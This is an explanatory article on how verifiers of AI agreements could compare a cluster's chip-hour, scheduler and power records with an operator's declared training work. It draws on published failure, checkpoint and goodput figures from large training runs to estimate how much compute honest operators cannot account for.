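# Legitimate unexplained compute in AI clusters

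## How a cluster's records are compared with what its chips did

An AI cluster is a group of computers with specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), joined by fast links so that many chips can work on one problem. Developers use clusters to train AI models, run finished models for users and try out research ideas. Several proposals for governing AI would have an outside party (the verifier) check what a cluster did against what the party running it (the operator) declares that it did. Some of the chips' time will match nothing in the declaration. Part of that time could have gone to hidden work. The rest is legitimate unexplained compute, which comes from the crashes, hardware tests, repairs and abandoned experiments that use up chip time at every cluster, including those run by honest operators.

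The gap matters most for agreements that restrict AI research. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification, and would have each party monitor the sensitive research it still allows. Most ideas in machine learning need testing, as Scher points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and the tests run on chips. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement enters into force. Human expertise would then no longer limit an illicit project, which would need only compute to run its experiments and the AI systems that design them. Scher's catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms therefore includes records of chip use and monitoring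 of declared chips.

### Clusters, schedulers and checkpoints

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that trained a language model between August and December 2025. The cluster had 63 nodes (individual servers) with eight GPUs each, or 504 GPUs in all. Sixty nodes were for training and three were spares.

Training adjusts a model's parameters over many steps. In each step, every GPU processes its share of the data, and then all the GPUs exchange results before the next step begins. One slow node therefore delays the whole job, and one failed GPU can stop it. To limit lost work, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state. After an interruption, the job restarts from the last checkpoint, and the chips repeat any steps done since then. These repeated steps are called the rollback. Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days on this fairly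 small cluster. Its operators also kept suspect nodes out of multi-node jobs, and three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions. An excluded node may sit idle or undergo tests, but the training job's records don't include either.

A scheduler, of which Slurm is a common example, is the software that assigns chips to jobs and records who held them and when. Usage is usually counted in chip-hours, meaning one chip for one hour (or GPU-hours if the chips are GPUs). *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for language-model development, multiplies a job's runtime by the number of GPUs the scheduler gave it, so a job with 32 GPUs is counted as 32 GPU-hours for each hour it runs. This measures how long the job held the GPUs, so a job that left all 32 idle would get the same figure.

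Most of the data needed to account for a cluster's compute already exists. Companies that rent out chips record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Compute accounting

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, compute accounting, most fully. The verifier estimates how much compute a cluster used in total and subtracts the declared uses that have passed verification. If those uses cover a high enough fraction of the total, the remainder is too small for a large violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same argument in chip-hours. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours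 are left over for a violation.

Baker and colleagues judge that a verifier would intrude less on unrelated activity by accounting for compute than by accounting for data, algorithms or electricity, which AI development also needs. AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms take up very little and electricity has many other uses.

No simple measurement gives the number of operations a chip has performed. A chip may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. Baker and colleagues offer three ways to deal with this problem.

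One is to assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier counts the hours in which chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the supply to each server. It then works out how many operations the declared model required and converts them into chip-hours:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared model operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{MFU}}$$

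Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model requires. The verifier deliberately assumes a high MFU, because an operator that trained more efficiently than assumed could finish early and use the chips for something else while the verifier still counted them as busy.

Alternatively, the verifier can estimate operations directly from sensors, chiefly from power draw and an estimate of how many operations the chip gets from each unit of energy. On the other side of the comparison stand the declared model operations, with an allowance for those that chips deliberately repeat to save memory traffic:

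$$\text{operations explained} = \text{declared model operations} \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}$$

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including repeats. The most conservative allowance is a ratio of 1, which assumes no operations were repeated.

The remaining approach is to match physical signatures. The verifier counts active chip-hours and accepts an hour as explained if the chip's power draw or data traffic over time matches the pattern expected of a workload the verifier has already confirmed.

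The verifier's cautious assumptions can leave honest operators with unexplained compute. Suppose an operator spends 500,000 GPU-hours training a declared model at an MFU of 40%, while the verifier assumes 50%. The formula accounts for only 400,000 of those GPU-hours, leaving 100,000 unexplained even though the chips did nothing but train the declared model. Baker and colleagues warn that honest operators could be "unable to account for their estimated compute use" in this way. They suggest that the verifier assume an efficiency that is achievable in practice, and perhaps help the operator reach it. Where the verifier estimates operations from sensors, the rules could forbid the operator to exceed the assumed ratio of HFU to MFU. These remedies help when declared work ran less efficiently than the verifier assumed, but not when hours are missing from the declarations.

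Signature matching can raise false alarms about honest operators. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work on a single H200 GPU and flagged whatever looked different. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was honestly idle. An unrecorded hardware test would presumably be flagged too. Detectors that look for training itself can instead flag honest work because it resembles training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that ordinary loads with a training-like rhythm, such as a repeating non-AI computation or inference requests at regular intervals, also trigger a power-based detector.

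### The residual and the noise floor

Whichever method the verifier uses, the result is a subtraction over a stated period:

$$\text{residual} = \text{measured compute} - \text{explained compute}$$

A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that is active throughout a 30-day month supplies 720,000 GPU-hours. If the records account for 650,000 of them, the residual is 70,000 GPU-hours, or just under 10% of the total.

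An honest operator's residual would vary from month to month because failures come in bunches, new batches of servers need testing, and research teams drop lines of work. The noise floor is the distribution of residuals that an honest operator would produce. Both its average and its spread matter. A verifier that knows the average can subtract it, but the spread remains.

Suppose legitimate unexplained compute averages 10% of the total at each of two clusters, but varies from month to month between 9% and 11% at one and between 4% and 16% at the other. A hidden project that uses 3% of compute would push the first cluster's figure to between 12% and 14%, above its normal range. The second cluster's figure would be between 7% and 19%, and in most months it would still look normal. The verifier therefore has to base any alarm level, and its estimate of false alarms, on how much the figure normally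 varies. To subtract the average, the verifier also has to know it independently, because an operator that expects the subtraction has a reason to exaggerate its normal waste.

The acceptable size of the residual depends on how much compute a violation would need. Baker and colleagues had in mind violations that use thousands of chips for several months, but research can use far less. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett on the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less than the capacity of eight H100s (a data-centre GPU from Nvidia) to develop, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations. An H100 has a peak rate of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 10<sup>21</sup> operations take about 700 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s supplies in about four minutes, or about 0.01% of its monthly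 capacity.

No plausible noise floor is that low, so compute accounting alone can't exclude small experiments inside a large cluster. Larger follow-up tests are easier to detect because they need more compute. Researchers have to run them to learn which ideas work at scale, since, as Scher notes, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly.

### Idle hours, busy hours and three levels of record

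Operators usually report lost time as lost productivity. Whether an hour lost in this sense adds to the residual depends on what the chip was doing and which records the verifier sees. The chip may have been idle, doing work that the operator later discarded, or running something that never went through the scheduler.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, logged 756 GPUs at an academic cluster every second for 31 days and matched the readings to Slurm's job records. They distinguish active execution from two kinds of idleness. In deep idle, no program is loaded and the GPU draws only its baseline power. In execution-idle, a job's program is loaded but the GPU does almost nothing, and power stays well above the baseline (about 110 watts against 35 in one job they show). In jobs of two hours or more, GPUs spent 24% of their allocated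 time in deep idle, 15% in execution-idle and 61% in active execution.

A scheduler records chips as in use for as long as a job holds them, even when they are idle. If the verifier measures only active hours but accepts every scheduler hour as an explanation, the records will account for more compute than the chips delivered, and the surplus could hide undeclared work elsewhere in the cluster. The verifier therefore has to count idle time the same way in the measurements and the records.

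Energy is easier to match. Lei and colleagues attribute 93% of the GPUs' energy to users' jobs and the other 7% to unallocated or deep-idle periods. The cause of that 7% is known, so it isn't a residual. The result suggests that power readings and job records can agree fairly well across hundreds of GPUs. However, the researchers discarded samples they could not reliably tie to a job, which are the samples a verifier would most want to see.

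As for the records, three levels are useful for sorting the losses:

- Level A: only the finished runs that the operator declares, with the compute each final model required.
- Level B: every job record in the scheduler, including jobs that failed or that someone cancelled.
- Level C: the job records plus records of node state, tests and repairs.

If a job crashes an hour after its last checkpoint, it rolls back to that checkpoint and loses the hour's work. The meter records the GPU as busy for that hour, but the final model contains none of those steps, so the hour is unexplained at level A. At level B, the job record shows who held the GPU, so the hour is explained, at least as a chip-hour.

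During burn-in, technicians run a new or repaired node under heavy test load before using it for real work, often before the scheduler can assign jobs to it. The chip is as busy as it is in training. Unless the technicians submit the test as an ordinary job, an hour of burn-in stays unexplained at level B as well, and only the test log at level C accounts for it.

| One lost chip-hour | State of the chip | Level A | Level B | Level C |
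|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback after a crash | Busy, work discarded | Unexplained | Explained by the job record | Explained, with the cause of the crash |
| Burn-in of a repaired node | Busy, outside the scheduler | Unexplained | Unexplained | Explained by the test log |
| Broken node awaiting repair | Idle | Unexplained only if the verifier counts idle chips | As at level A | Explained by the node's state |

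Compute that counts as "explained" at level B is only weakly explained. The scheduler database behind *OmniPilot* (2026), an advisory tool for running language models on shared clusters, records utilisation and how each job ended, but not which model ran or how fast. Of 500,000 jobs, only 903 could be identified as using vLLM, a common program for serving language models. A verifier with such records knows that someone held the chips but has little idea what they were used for.

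Level C has gaps too. Slurm can divide a cluster's time into allocated, down, planned down, idle and planned, according to Ubuntu's copy of the manual. Planned-down time includes maintenance that staff have reserved in advance, but the utilisation report omits reservations that staff create with a particular option, according to ManKier's copy of the *sreport* manual. SchedMD, which maintains Slurm, also warns that accounted time can grow well beyond actual use where jobs may share resources.

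The operator writes these records itself, and a dishonest one could log an hour of forbidden research as "burn-in", so the verifier can rely on an entry only as far as it can check it. For a training job, including the part lost to a rollback, the verifier could re-run a portion in a data centre that both sides trust, provided that the operator kept the code, data and checkpoints. Scher and Thiergart describe this check among others. A burn-in test leaves no model to reproduce, so the verifier would have to judge it from the test log, the power trace and the node's repair history.

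## What one interruption of a training run costs

Because the GPUs in most large training runs work in lockstep, a single failure usually stops them all. In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed one process in training jobs spread over eight GPUs, and six of the eight configurations they tried halted completely. After a stop, a large run goes through several phases before it is back at full speed. The chips are nearly idle in some of these phases and fully busy in others, so the size of the loss depends on what the verifier's instruments measure.

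### From the fault to the next new step

Some faults end the job at once with an error message. Others leave it hanging because the healthy GPUs are waiting in a collective operation, an exchange of data in which every GPU has to take part. NCCL, Nvidia's library for these exchanges, times out after ten minutes by default, according to *FFTrainer* (2025).

Hangs can last much longer than that. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) describes a run on 16 GPUs that stalled after about five hours, seven steps before its end. One process had slightly less data than the rest, so it finished early and tried to save a checkpoint while the other fifteen were still exchanging training results. Each side then waited for the other. No error appeared, and three hours passed before a watchdog timer exposed the problem. The hang used 48 GPU-hours. The run had saved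 no checkpoint, so it also lost about 85 GPU-hours of finished training. The total was roughly 130 GPU-hours, about one and a half times what the whole run needed.

The operator then has to find the fault, and the reserved chips can't return to useful work until it does (*SCOUT*, 2026). Meta has a tool that collects traces from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which process the others are waiting for. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 1,500 deliberately injected failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them. When a diagnosis is less exact, the operator may remove healthy machines along with the broken ones. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a hang that automatic analysis traced to a group of six machines. The system replaced all six and restarted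 the run. Several days of stress tests, which don't appear in the training job's records, then showed that two of the machines were defective.

Once the operator knows what to replace, it stops the job, finds substitute machines and starts again. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao et al., 2024) gives average times for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs. A restart takes about six and a half minutes: half a minute to stop the job and clean up, one and a half to reschedule it, and almost four and a half to initialize it. Initialization includes loading the checkpoint, setting up the NCCL connections, and a warm-up in which the software allocates memory, compiles code and starts the data loader. These figures assume the operator locates the fault instantly, so any time the job spends hanging is extra.

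Some phases take longer on bigger clusters. In Meta's tests, NCCL took 17 seconds to start on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Finding replacement GPUs took up to five minutes when the job released all its GPUs and requested a new set, and much less when a few were kept in reserve. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

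Storage and software matter at least as much as size. On Lablup's cluster, where 60 nodes trained together, a restarted job took a median of 31 minutes to load its checkpoint and data. By contrast, *Leto* (2026) measured a system that keeps checkpoints in memory and has standby machines ready. That system took 35 seconds to finish initializing and load the checkpoint, and another 53 seconds to repeat the lost steps.

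The waits between attempts can be even longer. Lablup reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. One manual recovery took 53 hours. Restarts can also fail repeatedly if nobody has fixed the cause. One job on this cluster failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training.

After a successful restart comes the rollback, which Lablup put at 0.98 hours on average for 23 runs that ended abnormally.

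### What the chips draw while they wait

Kim and colleagues measured the power draw of their B300s during computation, hangs, checkpoint saves and idleness. The table combines those readings with the records that each phase would normally leave. The figures for loading and for the slow return to full speed are inferences from those readings.

| Phase | State of the chips | Draw per B300 | Record left behind |
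|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | Busy | 940–1,040 W | Step log |
| Silent hang | Waiting in a collective operation | About 190 W | Step log stops while the job record continues |
| Teardown and replacement | Idle | About 135 W | Scheduler entries and node states |
| Initialization and checkpoint load | Mostly waiting | Probably 135–190 W | Start-up log, storage traffic |
| Repeated steps | Busy | 940–1,040 W | Step numbers that occur twice |
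| Slow return to full speed | Busy, with gaps | Between waiting and full power | Unusually long step times |

The usual software counter for GPU utilization shows only whether a program is scheduled on the chip, so it read 100% on all but one of the GPUs during the three-hour hang. A verifier relying on this counter would have recorded nearly 48 busy GPU-hours, although the hang used only as much energy as about nine GPU-hours of training.

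Other measurements are consistent with this. Lei and colleagues measured raised power in execution-idle GPUs, and it had not dropped after more than half an hour. Their energy figure for one 44-second pause on a B200, the model before the B300, works out to an average of about 218 watts. But GPUs could remain in deep idle while their job was still downloading data. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a whole cluster's load can fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second when GPUs stop to exchange data, save a checkpoint or restart.

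Sudden drops of this size can destabilize the electricity grid, so some operators fill them in. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that runs dummy calculations on each chip whenever the real work leaves room. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200 accelerator. If such a program kept running through a hang, a power meter would show close to the normal power draw. The dummy calculations produce nothing that a verifier could check afterwards. An operator using this technique would have to declare it, and the verifier would need a way to distinguish it from a hidden job that fills the same gaps.

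### The loss formula

A short formula gives the approximate share of a run's time that interruptions cost. Let τ be the time between checkpoints, *c* the time that training pauses for each save, λ the number of interruptions per hour, and *R* the time from an interruption until the job is computing again. Saving takes up a share *c*/τ of the run. Each interruption costs *R*, plus the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half an interval:

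$$\text{lost fraction} \approx \frac{c}{\tau} + \lambda\left(R + \frac{\tau}{2}\right)$$

More frequent saves raise the first term and reduce the amount of repeated work. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which happens when $-c/\tau^2 + \lambda/2 = 0$. Solving for τ gives Young's optimum, also known as the Young–Daly interval:

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

At this interval, saves and repeated steps contribute equally to the total loss, which is $\sqrt{2c\lambda} + \lambda R$. The operator can't reduce the recovery term $\lambda R$ by changing how often it saves.

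Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or λ = 0.323 per hour. If a save pauses training for 10 seconds and recovery takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes, and the run loses about 9.6% of its time. Recovery accounts for 5.4 percentage points of this loss, and repeated steps and saves account for 2.1 each.

A verifier that looks only at the finished model and counts every hour in which the chips were available would find all 9.6% unexplained. Energy gives a much smaller figure. If the chips draw 190 watts while they wait and 1,000 watts while they compute, as on the B300, the lost time uses only about 4% of the run's energy. Repeated steps account for more than half of that, although they are less than a quarter of the lost time. (The example combines a failure rate from one generation of chips with power readings from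 another, so it is only a rough guide.)

The formula assumes that interruptions arrive at a constant average rate, independently of one another and of when the run last saved. It also assumes that τ and *R* are much shorter than the time between interruptions, about three hours in the Llama 3 example.

Real runs depart from the first assumption. On Lablup's cluster, operators sometimes stopped a run just after a checkpoint and lost only a few minutes of work, while a run that failed unexpectedly could lose two or three hours. Lablup therefore treats the optimal interval as a reference point. During the main phase of training, its cluster saved every 134 minutes, about three times the optimal interval of 45 minutes. Even so, saves and repeated steps took only about 2.2% of the time, because failures were 56 hours apart on average. Recovery took more, at another 3.4% for automatic restarts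 or 5.9% for manual ones, calculated by dividing the median downtimes by those 56 hours.

The second assumption fails on very large clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, with recovery taking up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. This calculation assumes that failures are just as frequent during recovery as during training. If failures happened only during training, each cycle would last 28 minutes, and 18 of those (64%) would be training. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the same change only lowers the recovery loss from 5.4% to 5.1%.

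Faster recovery helps more than better-timed saves. Meta's remedy divides the job into groups of thousands of GPUs that each train on part of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. *Leto* describes a similar case in which 131,072 GPUs have a failure about every 14 minutes, and an 88-second recovery would still take up 10.6% of the time. A verifier therefore can't tell from cluster size alone how much compute an honest operator would lose.

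### The Beam pretraining run

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the time lost in one large run. Beam is an open-weight language model whose pretraining, the first stage of training, ran on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. Reflection measures stability by goodput, the share of the run's time spent on steps kept in the final model. Goodput for the whole run was 77.0%.

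About 5.0 days were therefore lost, including 1.7 days when the cluster was being used for something else. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and the median recovery took 9.7 minutes from the failure to the next training step. Detecting the failure, stopping the job and rescheduling it took 5.5 minutes, and initialization took the other 4.2. At 9.7 minutes each, the 103 recoveries would have taken about 0.7 days in total.

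| Use of the 21.9 days | Days | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps kept in the final model | 16.9 | 77.0% of the run |
| Other uses of the cluster | 1.7 | Reported directly |
| Recoveries at the median length | 0.7 | 103 × 9.7 minutes |
| Repeated steps and long recoveries | 2.6 | Remainder |

The estimate of 0.7 days is probably too low because it uses a median in place of a mean. A few long outages can add a lot to the total while hardly changing the median, and some of Beam's interruptions may have been long. Several power failures took down the entire fleet. A bug in NCCL also kept network card failures from being reported as errors, so the job hung until a watchdog stopped it.

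Repeated steps could still explain most of the remaining 2.6 days, which come to about 37 minutes for each of the 103 recoveries. If all of that time were repeated work, checkpoints would have been about 74 minutes apart. Reflection saved every 250 steps, so each step would have taken roughly 18 seconds, close to the 20 seconds that Meta reports for its own large runs. Whether the time went to repeated steps or long outages matters to a verifier, because repeated steps use full power and a long outage uses very little.

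With Beam's interruption rate and median recovery time, and again assuming 10 seconds per save, the loss formula gives an optimal save interval of 10 minutes and a loss of about 6.5%. Beam lost about 15%, not counting other uses of the cluster. Reflection then relaunched the run for the last fifth of its steps, with changes to its alerts, checkpoint frequency and detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, a loss of 7.7%, which is close to the formula's figure.

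So the same operator, on the same cluster, had two very different honest losses within a month. An allowance based on the first 18 days would have been 19 percentage points too generous for the last three. (If the other uses all fell in the earlier period and count against its goodput, they explain about nine of those points.)

### Why a slow warm-up escapes goodput

Beam's training was also slow after each restart. It took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of normal speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it got back to full speed.

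Goodput doesn't capture this loss because it measures productive time, regardless of speed. A step that takes twice as long as usual still counts as productive for its whole duration if its update stays in the final model. Slow steps lower MFU instead, because the chips perform fewer useful operations per hour. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady operation but averaged 18% over all the steps it executed.

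This adds to the unexplained time in compute accounting. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection counts six operations per parameter and token, so the finished model required about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The cluster supplied 3.23 million GPU-hours. If the verifier assumed the steady MFU of 21%, the declared model would account for 1.96 million of them, or 61%. At the average MFU of 18%, it would account for 2.29 million, or 71%. The unexplained share therefore changes by ten percentage points depending on which of two honest MFU figures from the same run the verifier uses.

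The 71% should be close to the 77.0% goodput, since both estimate the share of the run spent on steps that were kept. Rounding in the MFU figures explains part of the difference. The two would agree almost exactly if the 77.0% were a share of the 20.2 days left after other uses. Repeated steps and long recoveries would then total about 4 days instead of 2.6. However, Reflection lists the 77.0% against the full 21.9 days and describes it as including those other uses.

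### Records that could explain the loss

A step log with times and restarts explains most of these losses. After a rollback the step numbers jump back, which shows how many steps the chips repeated. Gaps between entries show how long each recovery took, and long step times show the slow warm-up. The repeated steps start from the same saved state and normally use the same data, so their results should be close to the original ones. Comparing the two sets of results is a weak check by itself, because an operator could invent a crash and copy the earlier results into the log while the chips did something else.

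Lablup identified 523 checkpoint saves from bursts of writing to its storage system, and estimated the work lost in each run by comparing the time of the last burst with the time the run ended. A verifier with access to storage meters could do the same without relying on the training log. It would have to be careful about what each source counts, since Lablup's hardware records show 17 failures over the same period, while its training software shows 23 abnormal endings.

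The people who dealt with a long outage need to explain it. Reflection had two people on call at all times, and they entered every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and the action taken. A verifier could compare these entries with node states and repair orders. Even good records would leave some gaps. Reflection lists 99 failures from a later stage of Beam's training, and in one case the record doesn't show whether the recovery was automatic or manual.

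Continuous execution traces are the most detailed of these records. Reflection's training software logged the start and end of each labelled phase of its work, along with the machine, process and training step. The company used these traces to automate its goodput accounting, which is close to the calculation a verifier would need. But the traces record what the host computers were doing, so the verifier would still want power readings to confirm that the GPUs were doing the same thing.

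None of these records would account for the 1.7 days when Beam's cluster did other work. That period comes to about 250,000 GPU-hours, several hundred times the roughly 700 that were enough to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations Scher cites. To explain it, the operator would have to produce separate job records and evidence of what those jobs computed.

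## Interruption and goodput figures from published training runs

Beam lost 23% of its run time, or 15% excluding time when its cluster was put to other uses. Operators of other large runs mostly report smaller losses. Runs of different sizes are easier to compare by the number of interruptions per chip per day. For Beam, Reflection counted 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or 0.77 interruptions per 1,000 chips per day.

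### Meta's 32,000-GPU job

In January 2026, Salpekar and colleagues published figures for a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and an effective training time of 95–97%. If each server held eight GPUs, that is 0.29 interruptions per 1,000 chips per day, less than half of Beam's rate. The job still stopped about nine times a day, twice as often as Beam, because it used five times as many chips.

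Meta's job must have recovered quickly. It stopped nine times a day, or about every 2.6 hours, and a 3–5% loss is five to eight minutes per stop, including both the restart and the repeated steps. Beam lost about 46 minutes per interruption (3.3 days divided by 103 interruptions).

At level A, a verifier that counted available chip-hours would find 3–5% of Meta's unexplained. A verifier that metered energy would find the same share unexplained if the chips spent all the lost time repeating steps, but 1% or less if they spent it waiting. At level B, job records would explain the lost time if the job kept its chips during the restart.

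Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions by cause, or about 74 days' worth at this rate. They attribute 78% to hardware. The most common cause was GPU memory (155 interruptions), followed by devices on the servers' internal PCIe bus (122). Another 37 came from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, and only seven had no known cause.

That count of seven is probably too low. Another 61 interruptions are listed as "NCCL watchdog timeouts", meaning the software gave up waiting for GPUs to exchange data. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) explains that such a timeout can result from a user's bug, a fault in system software or broken hardware. If Meta never traced these 61 further, the cause is unknown in 10% of cases. Lablup, with a far smaller cluster, could not find the cause of four of its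 21 failures.

A verifier can accept that a job stopped without knowing why, but a known cause gives the verifier something else to check, such as a replaced memory module or an entry in a switch's log.

### Scaling up to 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which has 12,500 eight-GPU servers, would have only 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes.

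With a failure every 50 minutes, a 10-minute recovery would leave effective training time at 80% instead of 44%. Meta expects its redesigned system, which restarts only the affected group of GPUs, to reach the same 80% at the higher failure rate.

Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. A cluster of this size could well have more failures per server, since it spans several buildings and needs more network equipment to connect them. Older figures from Meta support both rates. The two research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied had 6.5 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean 81 and 29 failures a day at 100,000 GPUs. The close match with the newer figures may be a coincidence.

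The 80% for the redesigned system is also a calculation, based on a single test with 98,000 GPUs. The researchers deliberately stopped one of twelve groups of 8,192 GPUs. All training paused for about three minutes after the failure, and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. These pauses total nearly five minutes, but the calculation uses three. It seems to assume that Meta had removed two 45-second delays, though Meta still planned to confirm this with another test at that scale. With the measured pauses, effective training time would be about 72%.

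The redesign also changes what a verifier would observe. After an ordinary failure, the power draw of the whole cluster drops. In the new system, most of the cluster soon resumes training while a group of 8,192 GPUs stays out for up to ten minutes, perhaps dozens of times a day. An operator could claim that a group was recovering when it was doing other work, so the verifier would need separate power readings for each group. Google has described a similar system for Gemini 2.5, in which training continues on fewer TPUs after a local failure, but Salpekar and colleagues note that Google gives no further details.

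### ByteDance's production runs

ByteDance uses ByteRobust to detect failures and restart jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* covers two runs on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, trained for three months, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, trained for one month.

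ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in the dense run and 125 in the shorter one, or 0.20 and 0.43 per 1,000 chips per day. These totals include 20 and 31 occasions when engineers deliberately stopped training to change the code or data. Effective training time was up to 97% in both runs. It fell slightly near the end, when engineers began training on longer texts and their new code caused several failures. At 97%, the dense run would have lost about 22 minutes per incident.

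Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, mentions ByteDance's 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months next to the 419 interruptions of Meta's Llama 3 run. The ByteDance numbers cover all 778,135 training jobs on its platform, so they don't show that its training failed a hundred times as often as Meta's. The platform's full list has about 55,400 incidents, one for every 14 jobs, and includes 9,582 manual restarts. Without the GPU-hours of those jobs, nobody can turn the total into a rate per chip.

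Manual restarts can account for most of the interruptions in a run that is still changing. A ByteDance job on about 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, or about 2.8 per 1,000 chips per day. Some restarts followed infrastructure failures, and others were made deliberately to change the training method. Engineers sometimes went back a few steps to check that the new code gave exactly the same results as the old. A verifier that assumed every repeated step followed a fault would wrongly suspect these engineers.

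ByteDance's engineers also made the training code faster during the runs, and MFU ended at 1.25 times its initial level in the dense run and 1.58 times in the mixture-of-experts run. If the verifier applied the final MFU to the whole mixture-of-experts run, 37% of the compute in the run's first hours would look unexplained. Effective training time doesn't reflect this change in MFU, just as goodput didn't reflect Beam's slow warm-up.

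### Solar Open

The cluster Lablup describes used 480 of its 504 GPUs to train Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. The number of interruptions depends on what Lablup counts. It reports 17 failures in 55 days, 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours of training, and 21 failures in 14 periods of downtime. Depending on the count, the rate is about 0.6 or 0.9 interruptions per 1,000 chips per day.

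Over 73 days, the scheduler recorded 224 multi-node sessions. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that people started by hand reached training.

Lablup reports that large training sessions occupied the cluster 96.6% of the time. This figure overstates goodput because it counts all the time sessions held the chips, including loading, repeated steps and failed restarts. Applying the loss formula with Lablup's measured recovery times gives a productive share closer to 92–94%. A verifier that accepted every scheduler hour would count only the remaining 3.4% as unallocated.

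The units in published figures need checking. Lablup reports that failed automatic retries took up 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. But 2.7% of the 1,294 hours of training is 35 hours for the whole job, or nearly 17,000 GPU-hours across 480 GPUs.

### Llama 3 and Meta's research clusters

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 405B run is still the usual reference point. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or 0.47 per 1,000 chips per day. Borrill attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware and gives an effective training time of over 90%, which means an average loss of less than 19 minutes per interruption.

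The average gap between those interruptions was 3.1 hours, but the ByteDance paper gives 2.78 hours and Lao and colleagues give 2.7. A gap of 2.78 hours would mean 466 interruptions, so the shorter figures probably include 47 planned maintenance stops, although the ByteDance paper describes all the interruptions as hardware failures.

Kokolis and colleagues cover whole clusters, which is closer to what a verifier would see. They studied 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which have about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s (the generation before the H100). Together, the clusters ran four million jobs and used more than 150 million GPU-hours.

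RSC-1 had nearly three times RSC-2's failure rate, and staff replaced its GPUs about three times as often, although both clusters followed the same design. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's workloads may have put more strain on the hardware. RSC-1's 30-day average failure rate ranged over time from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug caused one rise, and bad network links on a few servers caused another.

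Larger jobs fail sooner. Kokolis and colleagues give an average time to failure of 47.7 days for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. They project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. The 7.9 hours is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The projections imply 29 hours for 1,024 GPUs, and elsewhere the paper gives around 10 hours for jobs on about 4,000 GPUs. Failures of smaller jobs were less predictable because some experiments crashed in groups. A verifier should therefore be careful with the 7.9-hour figure, which Lao and colleagues repeat.

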